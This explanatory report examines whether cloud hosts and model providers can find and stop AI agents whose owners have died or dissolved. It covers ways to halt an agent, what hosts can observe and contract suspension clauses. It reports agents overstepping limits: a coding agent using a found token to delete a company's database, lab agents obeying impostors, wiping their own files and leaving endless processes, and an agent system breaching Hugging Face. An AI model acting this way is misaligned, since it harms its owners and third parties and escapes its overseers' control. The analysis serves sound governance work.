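# Cloud and Compute Providers as Backstop Controllers of Unsupervised AI Agents

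## Agents that keep running after their customer is gone

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, over many steps. Some agents run only while a person is using them. Others run day and night on a computer rented over the internet from a cloud provider, and they keep going as long as the computer is on and the firms that supply the agent are paid. If the person who set up such an agent dies, or the business behind it dissolves, the program keeps working as before, for example by continuing to answer emails.

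Most proposals for governing agents assume that someone is available to take responsibility for them. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, argue that logging, human oversight, incident response and legal liability all depend on being able to find the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. If the principal is gone, the firms that supply the machine and the model may be the only parties left who can stop the agent. It is not settled whether those firms should have the authority, or even a duty, to do so.

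### The parts of an agent and the firms that supply them

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents in a laboratory setting early in 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Their set-up is a useful guide to the parts of a long-running agent because those parts came from different suppliers.

The program was OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to chat channels, tools and a timer. Each agent had its own virtual machine (part of a physical server that acts as a separate computer), which ran around the clock at the cloud company Fly.io and had 20 gigabytes of disk. A firm in Fly.io's position is called the host. The timer lets an agent act when nobody has written to it. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every thirty minutes, in which the model works through a checklist, and the agent can also schedule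 jobs for particular times.

The model ran outside the agent's server. At each step, the agent program sends the model a long text containing instructions, notes and any new input, and the model replies with the next action. Some of the agents used Claude Opus, from Anthropic, and others used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model provider, the firm that answers these calls, is sometimes also the host. It can interrupt an agent without touching the server. When an agent running on Kimi tried to summarise news about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the provider's interface cut off the reply with an "unknown error".

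In this design, the agent's memory is a folder of plain text files on the machine's disk. They hold the agent's operating instructions, its persona, notes about its user, a daily log and a list of longer-lasting facts. The program gives the main files to the model at every turn, and the agent can rewrite any of them, including its instructions.

Agents also use credentials, the keys and passwords that give them access to other systems. The laboratory agents had accounts on the chat service Discord and mailboxes at ProtonMail. A single stored key can let an agent do serious damage. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported an April 2026 case at PocketOS, a Texas company that makes software for rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system, and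 used it to delete the company's production database and all backups in nine seconds. PocketOS was the customer, Cursor supplied the agent, and the model was Anthropic's Claude.

Finally, the agent needs a means of payment. This is usually a card or prepaid balance in the customer's name, so the agent doesn't have to earn anything. The agent can also use its own money. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold cryptocurrency wallets and issue tokens to pay their own running costs.

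In a hypothetical case, two partners run a small firm that sells spare parts for coffee machines. Their agent answers customers' email and orders stock from suppliers. A host charges $100 a month for its server and a model provider charges $300 a month for its calls, both paid from a prepaid balance of $4,000. The partners dissolve the firm, each assuming that the other has switched the agent off. The balance lasts ten months, during which the agent can go on quoting delivery dates and placing orders in the name of a firm that no longer exists. The agent's hosting account is paid up and breaks no rules. A supplier who ships on credit will probably learn that the firm is gone before the host does, when an invoice goes unpaid.

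### How a customer comes to be gone

The customer is the person or organisation that holds the account with the host and on whose behalf the agent acts. An orphaned agent is one that still runs although its customer is gone and nobody has taken the customer's place. Both conditions matter, because some kinds of disappearance leave a successor.

When a sole trader or hobbyist dies, there is normally an executor or heir who can in principle close the account or take it over, but only if they know about the account or the agent running on it. IEEE (2026), the engineers' professional association, warns in its advice on digital estates that outcomes vary by platform, that access is typically restricted by default, and that executors may have to work through terms of service and obtain court orders.

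When a firm dissolves, the customer no longer exists, though the people behind it are usually still alive. Both partners in the coffee-parts firm may be easy to reach, but neither speaks for the firm any longer. Hu and Fangting describe a slower version of this in decentralised autonomous organisations, which members run by voting on a blockchain. Members lose interest until there are too few votes to decide anything, and the organisation has no definite end date.

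When a company becomes insolvent, a liquidator or administrator commonly takes charge of its affairs, and once that person controls the account, someone is responsible for the agent again. The agent can still go unsupervised in the weeks before then, or when the estate is so small that nobody takes charge of it.

A customer who is alive but locked out of their account may badly want the agent to stop. On a blockchain, losing a key can mean losing access permanently. An ordinary host can check the customer's identity some other way and restore the account. This may be the customer's only way to regain control, because the agent is a poor judge of identity claims. In one of the laboratory tests, a researcher told two agents that somebody had taken over their owner's Discord account, and offered photographs and personal knowledge as alternative proof of identity. The agents would accept only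 confirmation through that same Discord account. Shapira and colleagues accept the agents' reason for refusing, that an impostor could have chosen the proof on offer, but point out that the refusal also shuts out an owner who really has lost the account.

Deliberate abandonment is an awkward case because, although some customers simply stop caring, others fund an agent and choose to leave it running. WAKE's *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents*, an independent developer's proposal, would let owners record during their lifetime which automated tasks continue after death and for how long, who gets access, and whether the agent is archived, reduced to extracted knowledge, or deleted. The proposal expressly leaves that last choice to the owner, not the platform. If customers left such instructions, a host that halted the agent early would be overriding a known wish rather than making a decision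 the customer had left open.

### Orphaned agents and ownerless ones

Companies already worry about agents whose owner has left, but they mostly mean cases where the customer still exists. Microsoft, for example, calls an agent ownerless when its creator has left the organisation. An administrator there can still assign a new owner or delete the agent, a step that Microsoft describes as irreversible.

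The distinction is easy to lose because the terms are used inconsistently. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, calls an agent "orphaned" if it keeps operating after its creator's account has been disabled, while Microsoft calls such an agent "ownerless". FSI-AgentGov's *Control 3.6*, part of a governance framework that draws on financial regulation, also uses "orphaned" for what Microsoft's screens label "ownerless". In law the word can mean something else. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) uses "Orphan AI" for a hypothetical system that clearly belongs to its parent company.

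Microsoft guidance describes how responsibility for a departed employee's agent can pass automatically to their manager without anyone alerting the manager, while the agent keeps its permissions. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists the transfer as a task in workflows that an organisation configures for staff who move or leave, so how automatic it is seems to depend on the set-up. NHI Mgmt Group's *zombie agent governance is the next offboarding problem*, which draws on a post by the vendor JumpCloud, reports that 55% of organisations have no central way to shut down an agent that goes rogue or whose human owner leaves. The figure deserves some caution because vendors sell the remedy.

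Even taken at face value, though, it concerns organisations that still exist. They may be slow to find the agent, but once they do, they can tell their host to turn it off, and the host need only comply. After the coffee-parts firm dissolves, no customer is left to give that instruction. A company with poor records can go from the first situation to the second in an afternoon if it closes while an agent that no employee remembers is still running.

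### What happened when ownership was unclear

*Agents of Chaos* shows how agents behaved when it was unclear who was in charge, as it always would be for an orphaned agent. The study did not test orphaned agents, because no owner died or disappeared.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish the owner, who configures the agent and can change or revoke its permissions, from non-owners, who only talk to it. The agents did not reliably apply this distinction. Two of them, Doug and Mira, complied with most requests from a researcher who was not their owner, including requests to list directories, create files and transfer data. A third, Ash, gave a non-owner a file with 124 email records after he said his request was urgent.

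A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash checked the user ID, which does not change with the display name, and refused. The same trick worked when the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access on the impostor's instructions. In another case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to keep in its memory a link to a "constitution" that the non-owner could edit at any time. New clauses in it led Ash to try to shut down other agents and to remove members from the Discord server.

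The paper attributes this partly to how the agents are built. They have no reliable representation of whom they serve, and the language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a claim of ownership is just more text. In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. The coffee-parts agent takes email from the public, so a customer or competitor could exploit it in the same way.

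In the laboratory, the owner often limited the damage, and an orphaned agent has no owner to do this. One agent, Ash, had named a researcher in a public post without asking, and the researcher used the grievance to extract one concession after another until Ash agreed to leave the server. The exchange went on for more than an hour and ended when Ash's owner, Chris, wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should stay. Chris also reinstalled Ash's email by hand after Ash had wiped its own mail setup to protect a stranger's secret.

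The study also found that agents started background processes with no end condition. Researchers tried four times to draw agents into endless work. In the first attempt, they asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it checked for about three minutes and stopped properly. In the second, they asked it to monitor a file that it was also to keep updating. Ash started two background scripts, both infinite loops, and reported that the set-up was complete. The third, a conversation between Ash and another agent, Flux, ended by itself after about six minutes. In the fourth, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers measure use). Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The tokens cost very little, but the result matters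 for orphaned agents because a passing request from a stranger left permanent processes on the owner's machine, and neither agent removed them.

None of this shows that an agent would run smoothly for ten months alone. People prompted most of the actions, the timers often failed to fire, and the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal without detailed instructions. The researchers set out to show that failures can happen and did not estimate how often. With software from that time, the coffee-parts agent might well have stalled on a broken login in its second week. A stalled agent still has customers' messages in its mailbox and valid credentials on its disk.

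Hu and Fangting expect worse than stalling. Once nobody monitors or corrects an agent, they argue, small departures accumulate as the provider replaces retired models, memory piles up, and the people the agent deals with keep shaping its behaviour. Their evidence is that Spore.fun's agents diverged after exposure to social media. The rest is design fiction about an imaginary technical standard dated 2035. The mechanism is plausible for agents on rented servers too, but nobody has shown it there. The decisive difference is that Hu and Fangting write about infrastructure built so that no one can shut an agent down, whereas a rented server belongs to a company that can switch it off.

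### Authority or duty, suspension or direction

Rules for the host involve two choices. The first is whether the host is merely allowed to step in or has a duty to do so and is held responsible if it fails. The second is whether the host suspends the agent or directs it, with other interventions possible between these two. Suspension is a reversible halt in which the host cuts off access or computing but keeps the data. Direction means giving the agent instructions, or using its accounts and credentials, in the customer's place. The two choices are independent, so a law could require hosts to suspend orphaned agents and forbid them to direct any.

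Hosts have reason to want the authority to intervene without a duty to do so. The authority would protect them if the customer came back and complained, and without a duty they would not be responsible for every orphaned agent they failed to notice. The suppliers and customers who deal with the agent have more to gain from a duty, because once the firm has dissolved they have no one else to turn to. People who are ill, travelling or locked out have reason to resist both, as does anyone who dislikes the idea of a host checking whether its customers are still alive. They can also point to a danger that Hu and Fangting identify in their fictional standard. If control of an agent passes to somebody else when its owner dies, someone could steal the agent by forging a death certificate.

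Interests divide differently over whether the host should suspend the agent or direct it. Suspension suits the host, which can stop a machine without understanding the customer's business. It also suits suppliers, because the orders stop. But customers waiting for refunds get no reply, and creditors or heirs may see a business lose the value it still had. These groups have some reason to prefer direction, if only so that the agent cancels open orders and tells its correspondents that the firm has closed. The host would then be speaking in the name of a firm it does not represent, and someone would have to decide what it should say.

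Hu and Fangting give three options for an agent whose principal is gone: terminate it, let it go free, or find it an heir. They reject termination because their blockchain has no off switch. A host can also stop the agent, keep its disk, and wait for someone with a right to decide. It needs grounds to do this, and those that hosts and regulators have worked out so far are misuse, danger, insolvency and unpaid bills. None of these applies to the coffee-parts agent until the balance runs out.

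## What a host can see and what it can switch off

Even with grounds to stop an orphaned agent, a host would need a way to shut it down and a way to find out that the customer had gone. On a rented server, the host can halt the machine in seconds, but it may have little idea what the machine does or whether anyone still manages the account.

### Six places to halt an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces through which the agent's program uses tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, their processors, and the power supply. Perez treats the model and the program as separate targets because the model only proposes actions and the program carries them out. Halting either one leaves the other in working order.

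The model provider can stop the model from producing anything more. For the coffee-parts agent, the provider would refuse calls from the firm's account. The program would keep running on its server and could still carry out any instructions it had already received. If the partners had set up a second model provider as a fallback, the program could switch to that one and continue. A model-level halt can also affect agents that nobody has complained about. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any agent that relied on them alone would have stopped getting replies.

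The tool interfaces normally belong to the deployer, here the customer who puts the agent to use. Cutting off one tool may not achieve much, because the agent may retry, pick another tool or find another route. If the coffee-parts agent lost access to a supplier's ordering website, it could email the supplier or order from a competitor. Once the firm has dissolved, nobody on the customer's side can cut off the agent's tools. The mailbox provider and the suppliers can still block the agent, but each can block only its own service.

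Both the customer and the host can stop the server the program runs on. This halts the program, its timer, and any endless background scripts like those the laboratory agents left running. The agent can't prevent this, because the host gives the command to the software that runs the virtual machine, not to anything inside it. Perez argues more generally that the program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. He adds that someone can start the program again elsewhere. With an orphaned agent, that would require a stranger with a copy of the program, or an agent that had already used stored credentials to set up a second server.

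The model provider again controls the model's servers. If it took them offline, the coffee-parts program would keep running, but its requests would return errors. The same would happen to every other customer using those servers, so no provider would do this to stop one agent.

Chip makers and regulators have only weak control over the processors. Perez observes that export controls govern who may acquire the chips, not what runs on them afterwards. Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews an authorisation. That would reverse the usual default, in which a machine runs until somebody stops it. The coffee-parts firm's prepaid balance already works a little like this, since the agent stops if nobody tops it up, but the balance could take ten months to run out. A control built into the chips could not single out this agent,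 because the same processors handle calls from many customers.

An electricity company or data centre operator can cut the power. This stops everything on the affected equipment, including other customers' work, and may corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what the agent did.

In the coffee-parts case, only a few firms can intervene. The host is the only one that can stop the program itself, but the model provider can stop answering its requests, and the mailbox company and suppliers can shut it out of their own systems.

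Perez's findings on missing ways to stop AI systems provide very little evidence about programs on rented servers, where the service already includes a way to shut them down. He had language models from two rival laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In 35 of those, nobody stopped a highly autonomous system, although someone could have built or authorised a way to do so. The missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal or institutional in five. Vehicles and robots account for 23 of the 30 technical cases, and software agents for only six. Perez also regards the degree of autonomy as the least reliable of his descriptive classifications.

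### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent's server prevents new orders but does not undo commitments the agent has already made. Suppose that on Monday the coffee-parts agent orders 200 pump seals on thirty days' credit and promises a café that its part will arrive by Friday. The host stops the server on Tuesday. The supplier still ships the seals to a locked unit on Wednesday, and the café's part has not arrived by Friday.

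Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping. A halt at any of the six sites cannot undo messages, orders or payments already sent, calendar or database entries already made, or records already changed. Pending actions also continue. If the agent had set up a monthly standing order on a supplier's website, the supplier's system would keep repeating it after the agent was switched off. An early halt is therefore worth much more than a late one.

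A halt can also come at a bad moment, for example after the agent has taken a customer's payment but before it has ordered the part. Perez compares agents with process plants, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. He argues that stopping an agent cleanly requires closing each scheduled task and outstanding instruction in turn. The host of the coffee-parts server couldn't do this because it has no list of the tasks. Most unfinished tasks at a spare-parts business will annoy customers rather than endanger anyone, but someone still has to find them.

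The people and firms affected by an agent often know more about what it has done than its host does, and they can act on that knowledge without knowing whose agent it is. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent system broke into the company's own systems in July 2026. By the time of the disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had removed the intruder and revoked the affected credentials, but it still didn't know which AI model was behind the agents. Five days later, OpenAI said that models it had been testing were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

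A supplier could do the same to the coffee-parts agent on a much smaller scale. It could close the firm's ordering account after two unpaid invoices without learning that the firm had been dissolved. But this would protect only that supplier, because the agent would still have its server, its mailbox and its other suppliers.

### What the host of a plain server sees

A host that rents out plain servers knows the name on the account, an email address, a means of payment, and whether payments go through. It also records when somebody signs in to its website or uses its programming interface to restart a machine or add a disk. Customers can also connect directly to the server. The host can see that such a connection took place and from which network address, but not who made it or whether it was a person.

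The host can measure how much data a server sends and receives, when, and which addresses are at the other end, as well as how hard the processor and disk are working. For the coffee-parts agent, it would see a small burst of traffic every thirty minutes, when the timer goes off, and more whenever email comes in. Some of the traffic goes to a model provider, some to a mail service, and a little to suppliers' websites. The processor is nearly idle because the heavy computing takes place on the model provider's machines. An engineer might guess from the addresses that the server runs some sort of AI program, but couldn't tell from these measurements whether it sells gaskets or summarises the news.

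The host doesn't normally see the content of an agent's traffic, because it is encrypted. It can tell that the agent sent something to a supplier at 10.04, but not that it was an order for pump seals. The agent's instructions and notes are stored on a disk in the host's building. Whether the host could read them depends on who holds the encryption keys, and some customers keep the keys themselves. Even when a host can read the disk, contracts and law limit when it may do so.

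The model provider can't see the server, but it receives the text that the program sends at each step. If a supplier emailed the coffee-parts firm to say "we hear that you have closed", the model provider would receive the sentence in readable form, while the host would handle only an encrypted version. The model provider could in principle spot an orphaned agent from text like this. To do so routinely, it would have to search its customers' correspondence for signs that they had died or gone out of business, which many customers would dislike. Perez describes a mismatch in which the party best placed to recognise a danger may have neither the authority nor the capacity to act on it. Here both firms can stop the agent, but the host has the billing record and the model provider has the correspondence, and neither is likely to know what the other knows.

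### What a managed agent service sees

Some firms sell a whole agent, not just a machine to run it on. The customer writes instructions and chooses tools from a menu, and the provider runs the program, so the provider has to hold the agent's purpose in a form its own software can use. Other hosts fall between these firms and those that provide only machines. They run a program the customer has packaged and store whatever it writes to its logs.

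In a managed service such as Microsoft's Copilot agents, the customer's administrators can see a list of each agent's capabilities, data sources and custom actions. Pentyala's (2026) blog walkthrough of Microsoft's agent management product, *Microsoft Agent 365 the control plane for AI agents*, shows the system instructions that set out the job of an agent called "Virtual Running Coach". Administrators can also identify AI agents' sign-ins in the logs, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. By contrast, the host of a plain server often can't tell a person's connection from a program's.

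A managed service also allows finer control. When Microsoft's Researcher agent operates a virtual computer, administrators can let it use all websites, only those on a list, or all except those on a list. A provider with this kind of control could stop an agent from ordering stock but still let it answer email, whereas the host of a plain server can only leave the machine on or turn it off.

These are tools for the customer's administrators. Microsoft has to store the same information to run the agents, but its staff may not read it, and may not learn much about orphans if they do. If the coffee-parts partners had used such a service, the agent's stored instructions would have been to answer customers' email and order stock, and the dissolution would not have changed them. With a managed service, the host can see more clearly what an agent is for but can hardly tell any better whether the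 firm still exists.

### Signs that the customer has gone

A host would have to rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as its emails to the customer bouncing. In the coffee-parts case the bounces might not start for a year or more, because the firm's email addresses would work until its domain name or mail service lapsed. A worse problem is that the agent answers the firm's email. If the host wrote to the same mailbox to ask whether anyone still used the server, the agent might reply that the firm was trading normally or click a confirmation link.

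Any check on whether a customer is still there therefore has to be one the agent can't pass. Perez argues that checks on who is giving a stop command should run independently of the agent being stopped, and the same reasoning applies to proof that a customer exists. A code sent to a partner's phone would be better than an email, but a partner who has half forgotten the server might enter the code out of habit even if the firm no longer exists.

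A long gap since any person last signed in is another possible sign, but many healthy servers have the same gap. Someone who sets up a machine to make nightly backups, collect weather station readings or run a small shop's website usually hopes never to think about it again. If the machine works reliably and the bill is charged to a card automatically, the owner might not sign in for two years. The agent's program, meanwhile, may use a stored key to send the host commands, so an account can show plenty of activity with no human behind any of it.

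Combining signs helps less than one might hope. Suppose an employee opened the hosting account in her own name and has since left the company. The host's emails to her bounce and nobody signs in, but the company is thriving and may depend on the server every day. The server is ownerless, but to the host it can look just like an orphaned one. A host that suspended every account with both signs would cut off customers who still use their servers.

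A failed payment is harder to miss, since every host watches for it. Because the coffee-parts firm paid in advance, its host won't see one for ten months, whereas a card charge might have failed within weeks of the firm closing its bank account. Failed payments also have many other causes, and expired cards are probably the most common.

Only one of these signs, a public register entry showing that a company has dissolved, bears directly on whether the customer exists. A host could check its customers against such a register every month at little cost, but only if it had their registered names or numbers, and many accounts consist of an email address and a card. Company registers leave out individuals and many partnerships, so the check would miss a hobbyist who has died and quite possibly the coffee-parts firm too. It can also mislead, because the owners of a dissolved company may have sold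 the business or moved it to a new company without changing the name on the hosting account, in which case the agent still has a customer.

### Ownership records at AWS and Microsoft

Large cloud companies already tell customers how to track who is responsible for each agent. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that every agent have a named expert responsible for its behaviour, performance and eventual retirement. It advises customers to keep a registry of each agent's identifier, owner, capabilities, dependencies and stage of life, from development to decommissioning. It also recommends reviewing agents every quarter to identify any that should be retired, and having an emergency switch that can immediately revoke an agent's permissions and halt it. AWS warns that without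 these practices a collection of agents turns into "a graveyard of undocumented services with forgotten owners", and that retired agents can keep running with active permissions.

This advice is sensible, but it relies entirely on the customer to appoint the expert, fill in the registry, hold the review and build the switch. After the coffee-parts firm dissolves, its registry may well still list a partner as owner, but nobody will check it at the end of the quarter.

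Microsoft's identity system distinguishes an agent's owners, who look after its technical side, from its sponsors, who are responsible for its purpose and decide when to retire it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor. Microsoft explains in its workshop guidance that without sponsors and owners, nobody is accountable when an agent behaves strangely in a security incident or needs to be suspended.

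Other features find agents that have no owner. Microsoft's 2025 notice *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* introduced a dashboard card, headed "Missing an Owner", that administrators can use to find these agents and then delete or block them. Pentyala (2026), in *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules*, demonstrates a rule that finds ownerless agents and reassigns them all at once to their previous owners' managers. The rule covers only agents made with Agent Builder, one of Microsoft's tools.

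FSI-AgentGov combines ten signals, including a departed owner, an expired licence, a broken connection to another system, and at least ninety days without activity. Microsoft's ownerless-agents card covers only one of them, so the framework calls for firms to reconcile all ten in a single register. Under its strictest tier, which covers customer-facing agents, the firm should suspend an agent automatically if nobody resolves the case.

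All of this could work well when one person leaves a company of five thousand. Someone in the personnel department records the leaving date, the date reaches the identity system, the agent shows up as ownerless or passes to a manager, and an administrator decides what to do with it. Each step depends on the organisation still existing. When the coffee-parts firm dissolves, neither partner will process the other as a leaver. Both accounts remain active, so the partner who set up the agent is still its sponsor on paper, and the dashboard shows no ownerless agents. Automatic suspension would not help either, because it applies only after something has flagged the agent.

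The other signals would not help much either. An inactivity check would not flag the agent, because it answers email every day. The rule that transfers an agent to its previous owner's manager would fail, because the partners had no manager. An expired licence is more promising, since it can happen without anyone at the firm doing anything, but the alert goes to the firm's administrators, who are the same two partners. The supplier of the service might notice that the subscription had lapsed, but would treat it as an unpaid bill rather than a sign that the agent has no owner.

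The coffee-parts firm could have prepared for this by naming someone outside the business, such as its accountant, as an owner of the agent. Microsoft allows guest users to be owners. It also allows service principals, which are identities for programs, so an agent's owner on record can be software. An accountant would outlast the firm, but she would still need to hear that it had closed, remember that the agent existed, and be able to sign in through an account in the firm's directory, which the firm would no longer be paying for.

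## Suspension under customer agreements and acceptable use policies

A host that learns its customer has gone still needs a right to switch the server off. It will normally look for that right in its contract with the customer, a standard agreement that small customers accept by clicking a button. The big cloud companies' agreements give them wide powers, but most of these depend on the customer having done something wrong or failed to pay.

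### Grounds, notice and time to cure

Under its customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) can suspend some or all of a customer's services if the customer's use might threaten security, damage other customers' systems, expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or be fraudulent. It can also suspend services for a material breach of the agreement, for unpaid fees, or if the customer has stopped operating normally or entered insolvency or dissolution proceedings. AWS must "reasonably determine" that one of these grounds applies, and the suspension can begin as soon as it gives notice.

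AWS can give notice simply by emailing the address on the account, and the notice takes effect when AWS sends the email, whether or not it arrives. Google's cloud terms have a similar rule (Google, 2025). A missing customer therefore can't delay a suspension by not reading the warning, which in the coffee-parts case might be read only by the agent.

AWS can terminate a suspended account if the customer has not fixed the problem within 30 days of the suspension, or immediately if the problem can't be fixed. To terminate for a material breach without suspending first, AWS must give the customer 30 days from notice to fix the breach.

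Google acts faster when the complaint is about conduct. If a customer breaks the acceptable use policy, the host's list of forbidden uses, Google asks the customer to correct the violation and can suspend the service if that hasn't happened within 24 hours. It can skip the 24 hours if it needs to protect its services or other customers, if it suspects that an outsider has accessed the account, if the law requires it, or if the customer has broken certain restrictions, such as the ban on mining cryptocurrency without permission. Google commits to lifting the suspension once its cause is resolved. To terminate for a material breach, it must give written notice and wait 30 days. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that in September 2026 Google added a right to terminate immediately when it reasonably determines that a customer's breach can't be cured.

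Microsoft's terms for Azure, its cloud service, are broadly similar. Microsoft can suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy or is otherwise in material breach. It promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary and to give notice first unless it believes it must act immediately.

The time to cure protects customers who have made a mistake and are around to correct it. With an orphaned agent, it mostly delays the halt. It could also prevent the halt altogether, since an agent that reads the firm's email might see Google's warning and keep the account open by deleting the offending file within 24 hours. Nobody at Google would have any reason to ask who had responded.

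### Customers who have "ceased to operate"

Of these grounds, only one at AWS concerns whether the customer is still in business. AWS can suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course", has handed over its assets for the benefit of its creditors, or is the subject of "any bankruptcy, reorganization, liquidation, dissolution or similar proceeding".

This covers the coffee-parts firm fairly well. If the partners filed papers to dissolve it, AWS could point to the dissolution. If they simply agreed to stop, AWS would have to rely on the firm's having ceased to operate. Most people would agree that a business is no longer operating in the ordinary course once both its owners have walked away, but from outside this one still appears to be, because the agent answers emails within half an hour and sends orders to suppliers.

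The wording is harder to apply to a sole trader who has died. Death is not on the list, and an executor's work on an estate is not obviously a "similar proceeding". AWS could argue that the business ceased to operate when its owner died. But if the trader's bank has not heard of the death and the card still works, AWS keeps getting paid and nothing prompts it to make that argument. The wording fits a hobbyist even less well. Someone who kept an agent to sort family photographs was never operating a business, so it would be strange to say that they had ceased to.

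The clause does not cover customers who abandon an agent but carry on with their lives or businesses. It also does not cover a decentralised organisation whose members have gradually stopped voting, at least until somebody can say when the organisation ceased to operate. It rightly excludes customers who are ill or locked out.

The clause also applies to customers who are still supervising their agents. AWS could suspend a company in reorganisation even if it is still trading under an administrator who watches its agents closely, subject to insolvency law. It could also suspend a business whose owners have moved it to a new company. AWS treats a transfer of the agreement without its written consent as void, so on paper the customer would still be the old, dissolved company, even though someone is in charge of the agent. This makes more sense if the clause is meant to protect AWS as a creditor.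 The events it lists are ones that make a supplier worry about being paid, and a customer's death does not raise that worry if the card still works.

Google's earlier terms had a comparable clause, which let either side terminate if the other "ceases its business operations" or entered insolvency proceedings that were not dismissed within 90 days. Google removed termination for insolvency on 13 October 2025, according to its log of changes (Google, 2026), which gives no reason. The terms of that date no longer mention a customer that ceases business either. AWS appears not to have changed its clause, since no entry after October 2023 in the list of amendments to AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) mentions suspension.

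Google still has a rule for dormant projects, but it would not apply to a working agent whose project incurs fees. Google can shut down a project on 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project has incurred no fees and either nobody has opened the administration console or the project has had no network traffic. The coffee-parts partners would meet the console condition by never signing in, but their server costs $100 a month, so Google could not use the rule to shut their project down.

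### Ending an account without a reason

AWS and Google can both end a cloud account for any reason on 30 days' notice. They therefore already have the authority to stop any orphaned agent, including the dead hobbyist's photograph sorter, without proving that anyone has died. Except under the AWS clause, however, they can't suspend an agent quickly on the ground that its customer has gone.

The power a host relies on affects how soon it can stop an agent. If a supplier sent the host proof on 1 March that the coffee-parts firm had dissolved, AWS could suspend service that day under its ceased-to-operate clause. It could then terminate on 31 March if nobody had resolved the matter, or earlier if it decided that a dissolution can't be remedied. At Google, an agent that broke no rules and whose bills were paid would keep ordering stock through March, until the 30 days' notice ran out.

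The supplier would prefer AWS's quick route, but an heir or creditor who needs the firm's records might not. After a termination without a reason, AWS promises to keep the customer's data in place for 30 days and to let the customer retrieve it once all bills are paid. It makes no such promise after a termination for cause, which is how the quick route ends. AWS could serve both interests by suspending the server on 1 March and giving 30 days' notice that day to end the account without a reason. The orders would stop at once, and the data would stay until 30 April. The agreement does not require AWS to do this. Under Google's terms, the customer loses access to its data when the account ends.

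### Acceptable use rules and a well-behaved orphan

Hosts rely mainly on acceptable use policies to deal with customers who cause trouble. Google's policy (2025) first prohibits violating other people's legal rights. Its abuse guidance gives the examples of stolen credentials and keys, malware, phishing, and activity that triggers its cryptocurrency alerts. These lists do not include ordinary activity such as answering questions about gaskets.

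The coffee-parts server sends the same kinds of email to the same kinds of people the day after the firm dissolves as it did the day before. The only change is that no one is responsible for it anymore, so a rule about conduct can't allow what it did on the first day and prohibit what it did on the second.

An orphan's conduct sometimes changes. If a stranger talked the coffee-parts agent into sending spam, much as researchers manipulated the laboratory agents, its host could suspend it for breaking the acceptable use policy. If the stranger got into the server, Google could act on suspicion of unauthorised access. AWS might be able to suspend the agent for its orders alone, because its terms allow suspension when the use of its services "could subject" any third party to liability. An agent that buys on credit for a firm that no longer exists could leave the former partners facing a supplier's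 claim, and AWS would not have to show that anyone meant to deceive the supplier. This is probably the most useful of the general grounds for dealing with a trading agent, but it does not cover the photograph sorter, which harms nobody.

Hosts have begun to add AI agents to their terms, but so far only through new rules about conduct. According to its change log, Google added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and a definition of them in early 2026. A ConductAtlas summary, written by a language model and not checked by a person, says that Google's terms dated 12 October 2026 extend its existing use restrictions to customers' use of AI agents. For example, a customer may not use an agent for high-risk activities or to get around usage limits. None of the changes in the summary concerns an agent whose customer has disappeared.

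In February 2026, Google also restricted accounts that had been reaching its AI models through OpenClaw, the software that the laboratory agents ran on. Google was acting as a model provider enforcing its terms, and it restricted the accounts because of how they reached the models, regardless of whether a particular agent was useful, harmful or orphaned. An orphaned agent that depended on such an account would have lost access to its model, as would an agent whose owner was actively supervising it. The episode is good evidence that a provider can cut off agents when it sees its terms being broken, but no evidence that it can identify the unsupervised ones.

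### What the contract does not give the host

The powers described so far only let the host stop something, and the agreements give it no right to run the customer's affairs. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as needed to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. That content includes the agent's instructions, its notes and the password for its mailbox.

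Suppose an AWS employee, trying to help, adds a line to the coffee-parts agent's instructions telling it to reply that the firm has closed. She would be rewriting the customer's files for a purpose that has little to do with renting out a server. She could instead sign in to the mailbox and write to the firm's customers herself, but the agreement gives her no right to use the password, and another company provides the mailbox under its own contract. She would also be speaking for the firm, although under the agreement neither party is the other's legal agent or can bind the other. Google's terms also rule out agency between the parties. Hosts can't claim an existing right to instruct customers' agents, though whether they should gain one is a separate question.

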